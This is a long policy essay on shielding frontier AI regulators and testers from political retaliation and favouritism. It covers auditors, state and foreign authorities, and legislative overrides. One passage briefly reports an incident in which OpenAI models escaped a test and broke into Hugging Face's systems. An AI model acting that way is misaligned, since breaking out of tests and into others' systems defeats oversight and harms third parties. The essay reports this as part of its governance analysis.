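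AI developers also have a much stronger motive to hurt a competitor than brokers do. If one of 3,000 equal brokers closes and its customers spread evenly among the others, each gains about 0.03% more business. If one of five equal AI developers has to stop selling, each of the other four gains 25%.

Thomas sees this rivalry partly as an advantage, because some developer will always want the rules enforced against the others. That should help against favouritism, since competitors will notice when a regulator goes easy on one company. But rivalry would also encourage developers to exaggerate each other's failures. Keeping them out of decisions about individual models would reduce this danger, though they could still vote for rules that a rival would find especially expensive.

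Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, makes a related criticism for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele thinks an SRO could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs will not keep many newcomers out. Thomas is probably right about costs, but the reply is less reassuring about rules that favour the established companies' way of building models.

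The Cato essay proposes reducing the concentration of power by creating several small bodies, each for one kind of risk. One for cyberattacks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. A hostile group of competitors would then have to win control of several boards. But if a developer needed approval from every body, any one of them could stop it, and a president would have more places to apply pressure.

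### Competing auditors

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, instead of a single regulator, to certify developers. Developers that choose to take part get protection from some lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. If officials put pressure on one certifier, a developer could move to another.

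The legal protection also gives officials a new way to retaliate against developers. A government that withdrew a certifier's authorisation could expose the certifier's clients to lawsuits without naming any of them. If only one of those clients were a frontier developer, this would work almost as well as penalising that developer directly.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, argues in Transformer against trying to keep politics out of decisions. He would "insulate the facts instead" by having accredited private testers measure what models can do and report to CAISI. Elected officials would decide how to respond. Many people would have the same findings, so no administration could easily hide an inconvenient one. The testers could not punish anyone, so the limits on private delegation should be much less of a problem.

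The main weakness of Freedman's plan, which a reader pointed out in a comment below the article, is that it would not have made the Commerce Department wait for private testers to agree before restricting Anthropic's models in June. The department would hardly have waited by choice. The plan would give a court or Congress better evidence afterwards, but it would not prevent a bad decision.

Wilf-Townsend makes a more modest claim about auditors, which is easier to defend. Officials direct a government agency every day, but they would deal with a private auditor mainly when they granted or renewed its licence. They also could not fire its leaders by letter, and the law could require a formal process before they ended its contract. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government must still carry out national security reviews and that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public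 agency.

An auditor with a one-year licence would face renewal four times in a presidential term, and might soften or sharpen a report each time to please officials. With a six-year licence, it would face renewal at most once per term. But the government might then be stuck with an incompetent auditor for years, unless it could prove misconduct or repeated errors.

### Who pays the auditor

Shielding auditors from politicians achieves little if the companies they audit control them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the businesses whose securities they rated, and many of their ratings proved far too generous. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence because it directly compared two ways of hiring auditors.

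Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories, and published the results in 2013. About half the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some measurements to check them. In the second year, these auditors earned more for accurate reports.

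Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation relative to those under the old system.

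This is strong evidence that paying auditors differently can make them more honest, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. It is weaker evidence for any single change, since the regulator introduced several together. The trial also dealt only with auditors who were too lenient, so it did not test whether the same rules would protect an auditor from officials who wanted a harsh report.

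Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would address both dangers, because a developer could not shop for a lenient auditor and an official could not send the strictest one to a critic. However, it would weaken the competition that Freedman relies on to improve testing, since auditors would no longer have to win clients. The government could restore some of that competition by giving more work to auditors whose results were confirmed when someone else repeated the test.

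An AI test should be easier to repeat than a smoke measurement, because testers can rerun the same version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But a repeated AI test shows only whether the first auditor ran it honestly, whereas the repeated measurements in Gujarat showed how much a chimney was emitting. Both auditors may be using an AI test that misses the danger.

The cost of checking auditors could also become a problem. Thomas argues that to verify auditors' conclusions, a government has to develop and run its own tests, which duplicates their work. Gujarat dealt with this by checking only a sample, which works well across hundreds of factories. But with perhaps a dozen important models a year, one missed error could matter a great deal, so the government might have to check nearly every model.

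### Political attacks on evaluators

Private evaluators are already political targets. Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, partly for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has funded much AI safety research. METR had investigated an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

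One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had finished, and METR has said it takes no money from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

The family tie is a fair concern. Rules for financial auditors generally treat a spouse on a client's board as a conflict of interest, and an AI evaluator could reasonably adopt the same rule. Membership of a movement is different because it concerns what people believe. If the government refused to accredit evaluators who worry about AI catastrophes, it would exclude many of the people who know most about testing for them. Repeating a sample of an evaluator's tests would be a better way to check whether its beliefs had affected the results.

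Evaluators are also easier to hurt than the companies they examine. A frontier developer can pay for years of litigation, but a small non-profit may depend on a few donors and on access that developers grant one model at a time. The multi-year agreements that Nguyen and colleagues propose would help protect evaluators from developers that try to punish them for unfavorable reports.

Such agreements would not protect an evaluator from the government. The most sensitive cyber and biological tests require security clearances, which the executive branch grants. A president could withdraw them from a private AI regulator's staff, as Trump threatened to do at several law firms in 2025. The board would stay in place, but the regulator could not examine the most dangerous models.

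## Do state and foreign authorities limit what one government can do?

State and foreign authorities can help expose retaliation by the US government, but they can rarely stop it. In June 2026, for example, British testers might have contradicted the Commerce Department about Anthropic's models, but they could not have lifted the department's export order. Their access to models is also fragile, since in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's testers until US agencies had examined them.

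### Several testers or several vetoes

No single politician controls every overseer, and outsiders can compare what the overseers find. If a federal agency called a critic's model dangerous and British testers found nothing unusual, the agency would have to explain the difference. The usual objection is that each additional overseer could also retaliate, and would add legal and paperwork costs.

Which argument is stronger depends on what the overseers can do. Suppose that a developer faces three, and that each independently has a 10% chance of being hostile to it. The chance that all three are hostile is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is hostile is

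1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If each overseer independently has a 10% chance of being hostile to a developer, three overseers that can only publish findings leave it unprotected 0.1% of the time, because one fair tester is enough to cast doubt on a false result. If each overseer can block a release, one hostile overseer is enough to do harm, and the risk rises from 10% with one overseer to 27% with three. A developer is therefore safest with many testers and few authorities that can block a release.

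| Authority | Who can direct it | Can it block a general-purpose model? | How Washington can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois | Nobody; voters elect them | No, but they can sue for fines | A federal law that overrides state law |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission can, within the EU | Trade threats |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government minister | No | Asking developers to withhold models |

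### Who enforces the state laws

In California, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose director the governor appoints.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the attorney general, who can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' filings. The governor chooses the department's head with the state senate's consent. Maria Vullo ran the department when, according to the National Rifle Association, she pressed insurers to drop the group.

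Illinois's SB 315 also gives enforcement to the attorney general, and it adds yearly independent audits starting in 2028. The bill passed almost unanimously, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), so Republicans supported it despite the president's opposition to state AI laws.

Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, and neither the president nor the governor can simply dismiss them. Some attorneys general use this freedom often. *Defending Colorado*, the Colorado attorney general's case tracker, counts 80 lawsuits that Phil Weiser had filed or joined against the Trump administration by September 2026.

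An elected attorney general is probably less likely than an appointed official to single out a company on someone else's orders, but more likely to do it for publicity. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) found that American states with elected utility regulators had lower electricity prices. That suggests elected officials are tougher on an industry when voters want them to be, but it doesn't show that they single out particular companies.

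Individual cases show that they sometimes do. Ken Paxton, the elected attorney general of Texas, investigated Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after it reported that ads appeared beside extremist posts on Elon Musk's social network, X. In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the investigation because it was probably retaliatory. In New York, Letitia James called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for attorney general, and later sued to dissolve it. A judge refused to dissolve the group, but a jury found in 2024 that it had mismanaged its money, which shows that a case can be sound even if the official who brings it has a political motive.

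The frontier AI laws limit how much harm a hostile attorney general can do. The attorney general must prove in court that the developer broke a specific duty, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which the main duties begin. By the earlier calculation, a 5% chance of a $1 million fine deters only disclosures worth less than $50,000 to the company, while the same chance of a $2 billion loss deters those worth less than $100 million.

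Attorneys general have more powerful tools under other laws. In 2025, for example, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and it made several safety commitments to them. Those commitments may have been good policy, but a hostile official could have used the same power to do far more damage than a fine under SB 53 would.

### The federal effort to override state laws

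President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025. It argues that 50 different sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models. It also objects to states regulating beyond their borders.

The argument about start-ups is weak for the frontier laws, since most of their duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Some differences between states are also easy to manage. California allows 15 days for most incident reports and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Fifty different definitions of an incident would be a more serious burden.

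An executive order cannot cancel a state law. This order instead directed the Justice Department to sue states. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny some broadband money to states that had them, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider how federal rules might override state ones.

The Justice Department created its litigation task force in a memo dated January 9 (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026), but other parts of the plan fell behind. Commerce missed its March 11 deadline for the list and still had not published it when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), after April 24. That also delayed the FCC's step, because its deadline runs from the list's publication. In March, Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to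 Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI* (2026) reported that guidance on $21 billion of broadband money would also be late. States were still waiting for it on September 30 (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

On July 1, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

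The administration's most visible action in court helped xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI sued Colorado on April 9 over its ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity. This was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notices to the public.

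Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department backed xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The department may have been following existing policy rather than favouring xAI, since it can only join lawsuits that someone has brought, and the executive order had criticised Colorado's law four months before xAI sued. Minnesota's ban fits that explanation less well, because the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. A fair test of favouritism would be whether the department helps a developer with worse political connections in a similar case.

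None of this has overturned the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. However, the order directed Commerce to list laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. All three laws mostly require disclosure, so a future list could include them.

Congress could override the states much more effectively. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override the core of the states' frontier AI laws, so state attorneys general would lose most of what they enforce under those laws. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their protections for minors.

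Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, instead proposed "floor preemption" on November 19, which would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal law and override weaker ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's chances there. But it is often unclear which of two laws is stronger. For example, a state might demand faster reports than the federal law but from fewer companies. If a federal agency decided which law was stronger, it could spare the laws of friendly states and override those of hostile ones, so it would be safer to leave the decision to courts.

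A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This combination is risky for a developer out of favour, because federal officials would gain the power to do the most damage and the states would lose much of their authority to gather evidence that might contradict them. Federal enforcement has also moved closer to the White House. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a group that coordinates the department's AI cases and serves as its main link to the president's Super Intelligence Force.

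In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Congress could meet that request with a law that states can also enforce, so several authorities would enforce a single set of rules.

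### Europe's divided system

The EU's AI Act makes national authorities responsible for most supervision of how companies use AI, for example to rank job applicants. They must act "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Act has almost no rules on how governments may appoint or dismiss the people who run these authorities.

European data protection law is much stricter. It forbids data protection commissioners to take instructions from anyone, and governments may dismiss them early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by replacing its data protection office with a new one and ending the supervisor's term early. No outside court could have protected Mexico's autonomous regulators in this way. An AI authority might not get the same protection,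 because the AI Act's wording is weaker.

The AI Office matters more for frontier developers because it oversees general-purpose models, including those from American companies. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the French president cannot order the Office to treat a French developer leniently. But the Office has no comparable protection from the commissioners, who are mostly career politicians. The commissioner responsible for digital policy can influence which cases the Office pursues.

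The penalties are also far larger than in the American states. The Commission can fine a general-purpose model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. The company has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Office about a dangerous model, which gives outsiders some influence over what the Office investigates.

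The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, so the US government can respond to a decision about one AI company by threatening tariffs on European cars. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the Commission had delayed a fine on Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner objected. The Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and Trump threatened to retaliate with tariffs.

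Such pressure can reach developers directly. In December 2025, the US trade representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in response to EU digital rules. It named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target, though Mistral had done nothing to provoke this. The US government could also favour certain American developers by pressing the EU to spare only them, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

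Moving the AI Office out of the Commission would make it harder for the Commission to trade a decision about a model for a lower tariff. But since the *Meroni* case in 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to separate agencies, so the Commission might have to keep the final decision on fines even if an independent agency did the testing.

### Britain's testers and the September request

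Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute protects its director, and a minister can set its priorities, so it has little more formal independence than the US Commerce Department's testing centre. But the US president cannot dismiss the institute's staff or cut its budget. The institute can serve as a second tester, but it cannot block a release and depends on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily.

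On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners.

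That is a reasonable aim, because a model that finds unknown software flaws might find them in federal systems, and agencies would want to fix those first. The president's June 2 order already included a plan for the government to see new models before other trusted partners did, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains. The request also does not look like retaliation against either company, since it went to both, including OpenAI, which had a much better relationship with the administration.

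The official also said that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". British testers examined the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June, so the statement is accurate only if US agencies tested that model first.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to expand access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Neither company had a known legal duty to refuse Britain access, but Anthropic had already faced an exclusion from defence work and an export order that year, and had good reason to avoid another dispute.

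The administration reversed the request within about two and a half weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited on October 12 by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House did not immediately comment to Reuters on the reason.

Even such a short interruption shows that treating foreign testers as fully independent of Washington is risky. In the earlier example, the chance that all three overseers were hostile was 0.1%. Now suppose that one of them is a US agency, and that the government cuts off the other two half the time when that agency is hostile. The chance that the developer has no fair tester rises to about 5%, and adding more foreign testers would hardly reduce it.

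A British law could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. That would give the institute a right to access the models, but it would also create another authority able to delay a release, and a developer might launch later in Britain than elsewhere. Testing a model after release needs less cooperation, since anyone can use the public version, and it would often be enough to check a claim that one model is more dangerous than another.

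The June export order would have defeated even that, because it covered every foreign national and had no known exception for allied governments. Britain's testers could not have legally checked the American claim without permission from the department making it. Congress could fix this problem by exempting allied governments' testers from Commerce Department restrictions on a model, as long as they keep the model secure.

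## What does insulation cost in democratic accountability?

Insulation stops voters from removing the people who make decisions. This loss of accountability would be serious for an agency that could block AI models, because elected politicians have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. The loss is much smaller for a body that only tests models or applies a precise rule politicians have already written. When ministers need to overrule such a body, they can do it openly and for a limited time, as British and Canadian central bank laws provide.

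### The case for political control

Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The Supreme Court relied partly on this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and some supporters of independent agencies also take it seriously. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that voters can throw out a government that fails badly and still believe in democracy, but because they cannot throw out an independent agency, its failures may slowly turn them against the whole system. A disaster caused by a model that an independent regulator had approved would severely test their faith in democracy.

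Experts can also be wrong, or too close to the industry. Tucker does not think expertise alone justifies independence, because experts can publish their advice and let a politician decide. Many leading AI experts work for the developers, so a regulator that ministers could not direct might come to depend on the companies it regulates.

Security decisions also require speed and secrecy. Whether to restrict a model may depend on a new intelligence report or on how an ally would react. A president can weigh all of this together in a way that a commission of AI specialists usually cannot. Even Wilf-Townsend would leave national security reviews of AI to the government.

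The best argument for political control is that some choices are about values. Suppose testers find that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to cause a pandemic that kills a million people, but would speed up medical research enough to save 200 lives. The expected number of deaths is 100, so releasing the model would save lives on average. Many people would still oppose release, because they care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the average result. Better testing could make both numbers more accurate but could not settle this disagreement.

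Elections are a poor check on decisions about individual companies. Voters judge a president on the economy, wars and much else, and a second-term president cannot run again. Voters also cannot judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Wilf-Townsend notes that when the government restricted Fable 5 in June, the public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and the company's self-interested rebuttal. Elections can therefore hold politicians accountable for the general direction of AI policy much better than for the treatment of one model.

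### The disputed "safety-minded" label

Insulation may also protect a company that does not deserve its reputation. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. The signatories range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

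Some of the evidence for these charges is fairly strong. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Its share offering raised more than $81 billion and valued it at $1.5 trillion, so it has a lot to gain from a good reputation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and said that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who signed the statement, makes the related argument that a company that builds superintelligence because it cannot stop the race must do everything in its power to change that situation, and that Anthropic has not.

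None of this shows that Anthropic's warnings are insincere. Its leaders may believe that superintelligence is dangerous and that they would build it more carefully than their competitors. Several signatories also run other AI companies, so they have interests of their own.

A draft bill shows how hard it is to separate principle from self-interest. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft that would let the government block a model only by persuading a judge that there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and sees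 it as a win for the company's business interests.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", and that the thresholds came from California law. Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse, because it had withdrawn two models under a government order four months earlier. The same clause would also have protected its sales. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

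Legal protection should not depend on whether a company is "safety-minded". If it did, an official would have to decide which developers were sincere, and could use that decision to reward friends. Officials also should not restrict a model because they think its developer is a hypocrite, since a developer's hypocrisy is very weak evidence of what its model can do.

### Politicians for goals, officials for cases

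Defenders of insulation usually want politicians to write the general rules and independent officials to apply them to each model. A politician who wants a stricter rule then has to defend it against every company it affects, while one who intervenes in a single case may face opposition only from that company. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) accepts that the need to judge individual cases fairly is a reason to insulate officials, but not a reason to let them write rules too.

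British law draws roughly this line for banks. The Treasury makes recommendations to the Bank of England's supervisors about the government's economic policy, but since 2017 it has been unable to use its general power to give the Bank orders about supervising individual firms (Salib and Skinner, 2020, *Executive Override of Central Banks*). The Treasury keeps a narrower power to give orders when a supervisor's action would break the country's international obligations.

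The division works only if the rule is precise. If Congress required only that models be "reasonably safe," the official applying the rule would decide how much risk the country should accept, and voters would have no direct way to change that decision.

### Tucker's conditions applied to frontier AI

Tucker would let legislators delegate a policy to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if it met seven conditions. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the conditions in full. The table applies them to an agency that can block models and to one that only tests models and reports the results.

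| Tucker's condition | Agency that can block models | Agency that only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Fails | Mostly passes; others can repeat the tests |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Fails on stability | Probably passes |
| Politicians have trouble keeping their promises | Passes | Passes; they may want to hide bad results |
| The tools work, and there are outside experts | Doubtful | Doubtful; tests can miss dangers |
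| The agency makes no big choices about values, distribution or political power | Fails | Mostly passes |
| Legislators can oversee the agency | Doubtful | Passes if they can see the results |
| Public esteem can keep officials committed to the goal | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The most serious failure is that AI oversight has no clear, measurable goal like a central bank's inflation target. Suppose Congress told an AI agency to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% a year, and the agency did so badly that the true chance was 5%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would still be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After a decade, legislators would more likely than not see a perfect record and conclude the agency had done well.

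Congress could choose something easier to measure. Tucker suggests this for financial stability, with politicians deciding how severe a shock the system must survive. An AI law could similarly require a model's safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of attack by skilled testers. Legislators could check whether the agency enforced that standard, but a model might meet it and still be dangerous in a way nobody had tested. The thresholds in Anthropic's draft would not solve the problem either, because they specify how bad the harm must be but not how likely, beyond requiring that the risk be imminent.

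Public preferences are also far from settled. Tucker observes that nobody seriously campaigns for high inflation or more financial crises, whereas people disagree deeply about environmental policy. AI looks more like environmental policy. Signatories of the November statement include the founder of a movement to build AI faster and the founder of one to pause it.

Frontier AI easily meets the condition about promises. Besides wanting to punish critics, politicians may be tempted to approve a risky model to help the economy before an election. But Tucker warns that nearly every part of government has trouble making believable promises, so this condition on its own could justify independence for almost anything.

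It is less clear that an AI agency's tools would work. Blocking an American model does not stop a foreign one, or recall copies that people have already downloaded. Blocking a model could also move customers and power from one huge company to another, and a decision about early access could favour one country over another. Tucker thinks elected politicians should make choices of that size.

Secrecy would make oversight by Congress difficult. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime, because supervisors say they cannot publish a bank's condition, and legislators learn whether supervision worked only after a bank fails. An AI agency with classified test results would have the same problem. AI testers care about their reputation among researchers, but many could earn far more at a developer and might start to care more about what developers think of them.

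These conditions are one expert's view of what democracy requires, and failing one of them need not rule out independence. Money and Banking finds that the Federal Reserve does not fully meet them, partly because the law gives it no measurable goal for financial stability, but still supports its independence. An AI agency with the power to block models would do much worse, failing the conditions on goals, public preferences and value choices. Tucker would keep such a policy under political control. An agency that only tests models could have much more independence under the same conditions.

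### Overriding an independent body in public

Politicians sometimes need to overrule an independent body quickly. Tucker's principles allow this if the power is explicit in law and politicians use it openly. Britain has tried broad and narrow versions of this power.

The broad version, from 1946, let the Treasury give the Bank of England any order it thought necessary "in the public interest", after consulting the governor. The Treasury did not have to tell Parliament or the public about these orders. When MPs asked about this, the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, replied that secrecy might be necessary during a war or serious international tension.

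The Treasury has apparently never used this power, but until 1998 the threat of it ensured that the chancellor would win any dispute over interest rates. During the 2007–2008 financial crisis, Chancellor Alistair Darling asked whether he could use the power to direct the Bank's emergency lending. Officials advised that it might be legal, but the power was too crude to use even then, because Darling feared that a public row with the governor would be disastrous.

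The Bank of England Act 1998 removed monetary policy from the 1946 power and created a much narrower one. Under *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), the Treasury may give the Bank orders on monetary policy only if it believes the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It must lay each order before Parliament. An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case.

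This law still has weak points. The Treasury itself decides whether circumstances are extreme, and Salib and Skinner expect courts to be slow to disagree. The 28 days also exclude any period when either House is adjourned for more than four days. An order made at the start of a six-week summer break could therefore last 70 days without a vote. An AI law should make legislators return early or let a committee vote on their behalf.

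Canada relies more on publicity. The *Bank of Canada Act* (Government of Canada, 1985) lets the finance minister, with cabinet approval, give the central bank a written directive if the two disagree about monetary policy. The directive must be specific and apply for a stated period. The government must publish it immediately and show it to Parliament within 15 days or, if Parliament is not sitting, within 15 days of its return. Parliament does not have to approve the directive, and the Act sets no maximum period. A minister with a loyal majority might find this almost as demanding as the British procedure, because the main burden in both countries is defending the order in public.

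Salib and Skinner suggest that a narrow legal override may protect a central bank better than the American system, in which presidents press the Federal Reserve informally. Their argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it, because the British government has never used its 1998 power. They also point out that narrow powers protect ministers from lobbying. Members of Parliament repeatedly asked the Treasury to use its broad power, once in 1953 to get the Queen's portrait onto banknotes before the coronation, but made far fewer requests about the narrower powers. A minister with no general power over AI tests could similarly tell a donor that the minister had no say in a model's approval.

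An override is the easiest of these devices to use for retaliation. The British and Canadian powers over monetary policy affect interest rates for everyone, but an AI override could block a single critic's model. A minister could also favour a friend by releasing the friend's model after testers had found it dangerous. Overrides that block a model and overrides that release one should both require publication and a vote. Congress could further reduce the danger by letting politicians override general rules whenever they disagree with them, but individual decisions only in an emergency.

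### Hearings, watchdogs, audits and expiry dates

Legislative hearings make officials explain themselves to elected politicians. If the British government used its 1998 power, the Treasury Committee in the House of Commons would expect to question both the chancellor and the governor urgently. But legislators can also retaliate. A committee chair could repeatedly summon the head of one developer, or demand the developer's private messages and leak them. Such retaliation is harder when the committee questions the agency, on a fixed timetable, about all its cases.

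Inspectors general can read secret files and investigate complaints, so a developer that suspected retaliation could ask one to find out who had ordered a test and why. But presidents can replace inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A loyal replacement could investigate testers who had cleared a critic's model, which would pressure their colleagues to be harsher next time.

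Audits of past decisions are the hardest to abuse, because an auditor cannot block a model and works on closed cases. They are also well suited to finding favouritism, provided auditors examine decisions to leave a company alone as well as decisions to act. An auditor could still do some damage by choosing only cases that embarrass one company, but there are so few frontier models that the law could require a review of every case. Auditors should judge officials by what they knew at the time, since a restriction can look vindictive once the model turns out to be harmless.

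An expiry date on a restriction helps the developer because officials have to justify keeping the restriction, but an expiry date on a licence gives officials another chance to punish the developer when it applies for a new one. Congress could also put an expiry date on the agency's own powers, so that legislators had to review the whole system every few years. That would strengthen democratic control, but it would let politicians threaten to close the agency if they disliked its findings. A developer that wanted no regulation could also lobby Congress to let the law lapse.

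### A minister with secret evidence

Suppose independent testers have cleared a model for a Friday release. On Wednesday, an intelligence agency tells the minister that a hostile group has found a way past the model's safeguards and plans to use it to attack a power grid. Publishing the evidence would expose a spy. The developer has criticised the minister for months, so if the minister blocks the release, outsiders will suspect retaliation even if the evidence is good.

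| | Secret order | Published override |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Immediately | Immediately |
| What the public learns | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | That the minister overruled the testers, under which power and until when |
| Who checks the evidence | Nobody outside the government | A few legislators and a judge with security clearance |
| When it ends | When the minister chooses | After 28 days, or after three months if legislators confirm it |
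| Main danger | A false claim may never come to light | Publicity may warn the attackers |

The published override is as fast as a secret one, because the checks come after the order takes effect. Its drawback is that it warns the attackers. The law could reduce this problem by letting the minister delay publication for a few days if the legislators who see the evidence agree. Secrecy is also less useful once the public is using a model, because people notice when it disappears.

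The vote's protection of the developer depends on the legislators. To illustrate with invented numbers, if they confirmed 30% of unjustified orders, an unjustified order would last 28 days plus, on average, 30% of the remaining 62 days, or about 47 days. If the minister's party controlled the legislature and confirmed 90% of them, the average would rise to 84 days. Members of the opposition should therefore see the evidence too, so that they can object publicly without revealing it. Legislators will also reject some justified orders. If they rejected one in ten, a dangerous model would become available after 28 days in those cases.

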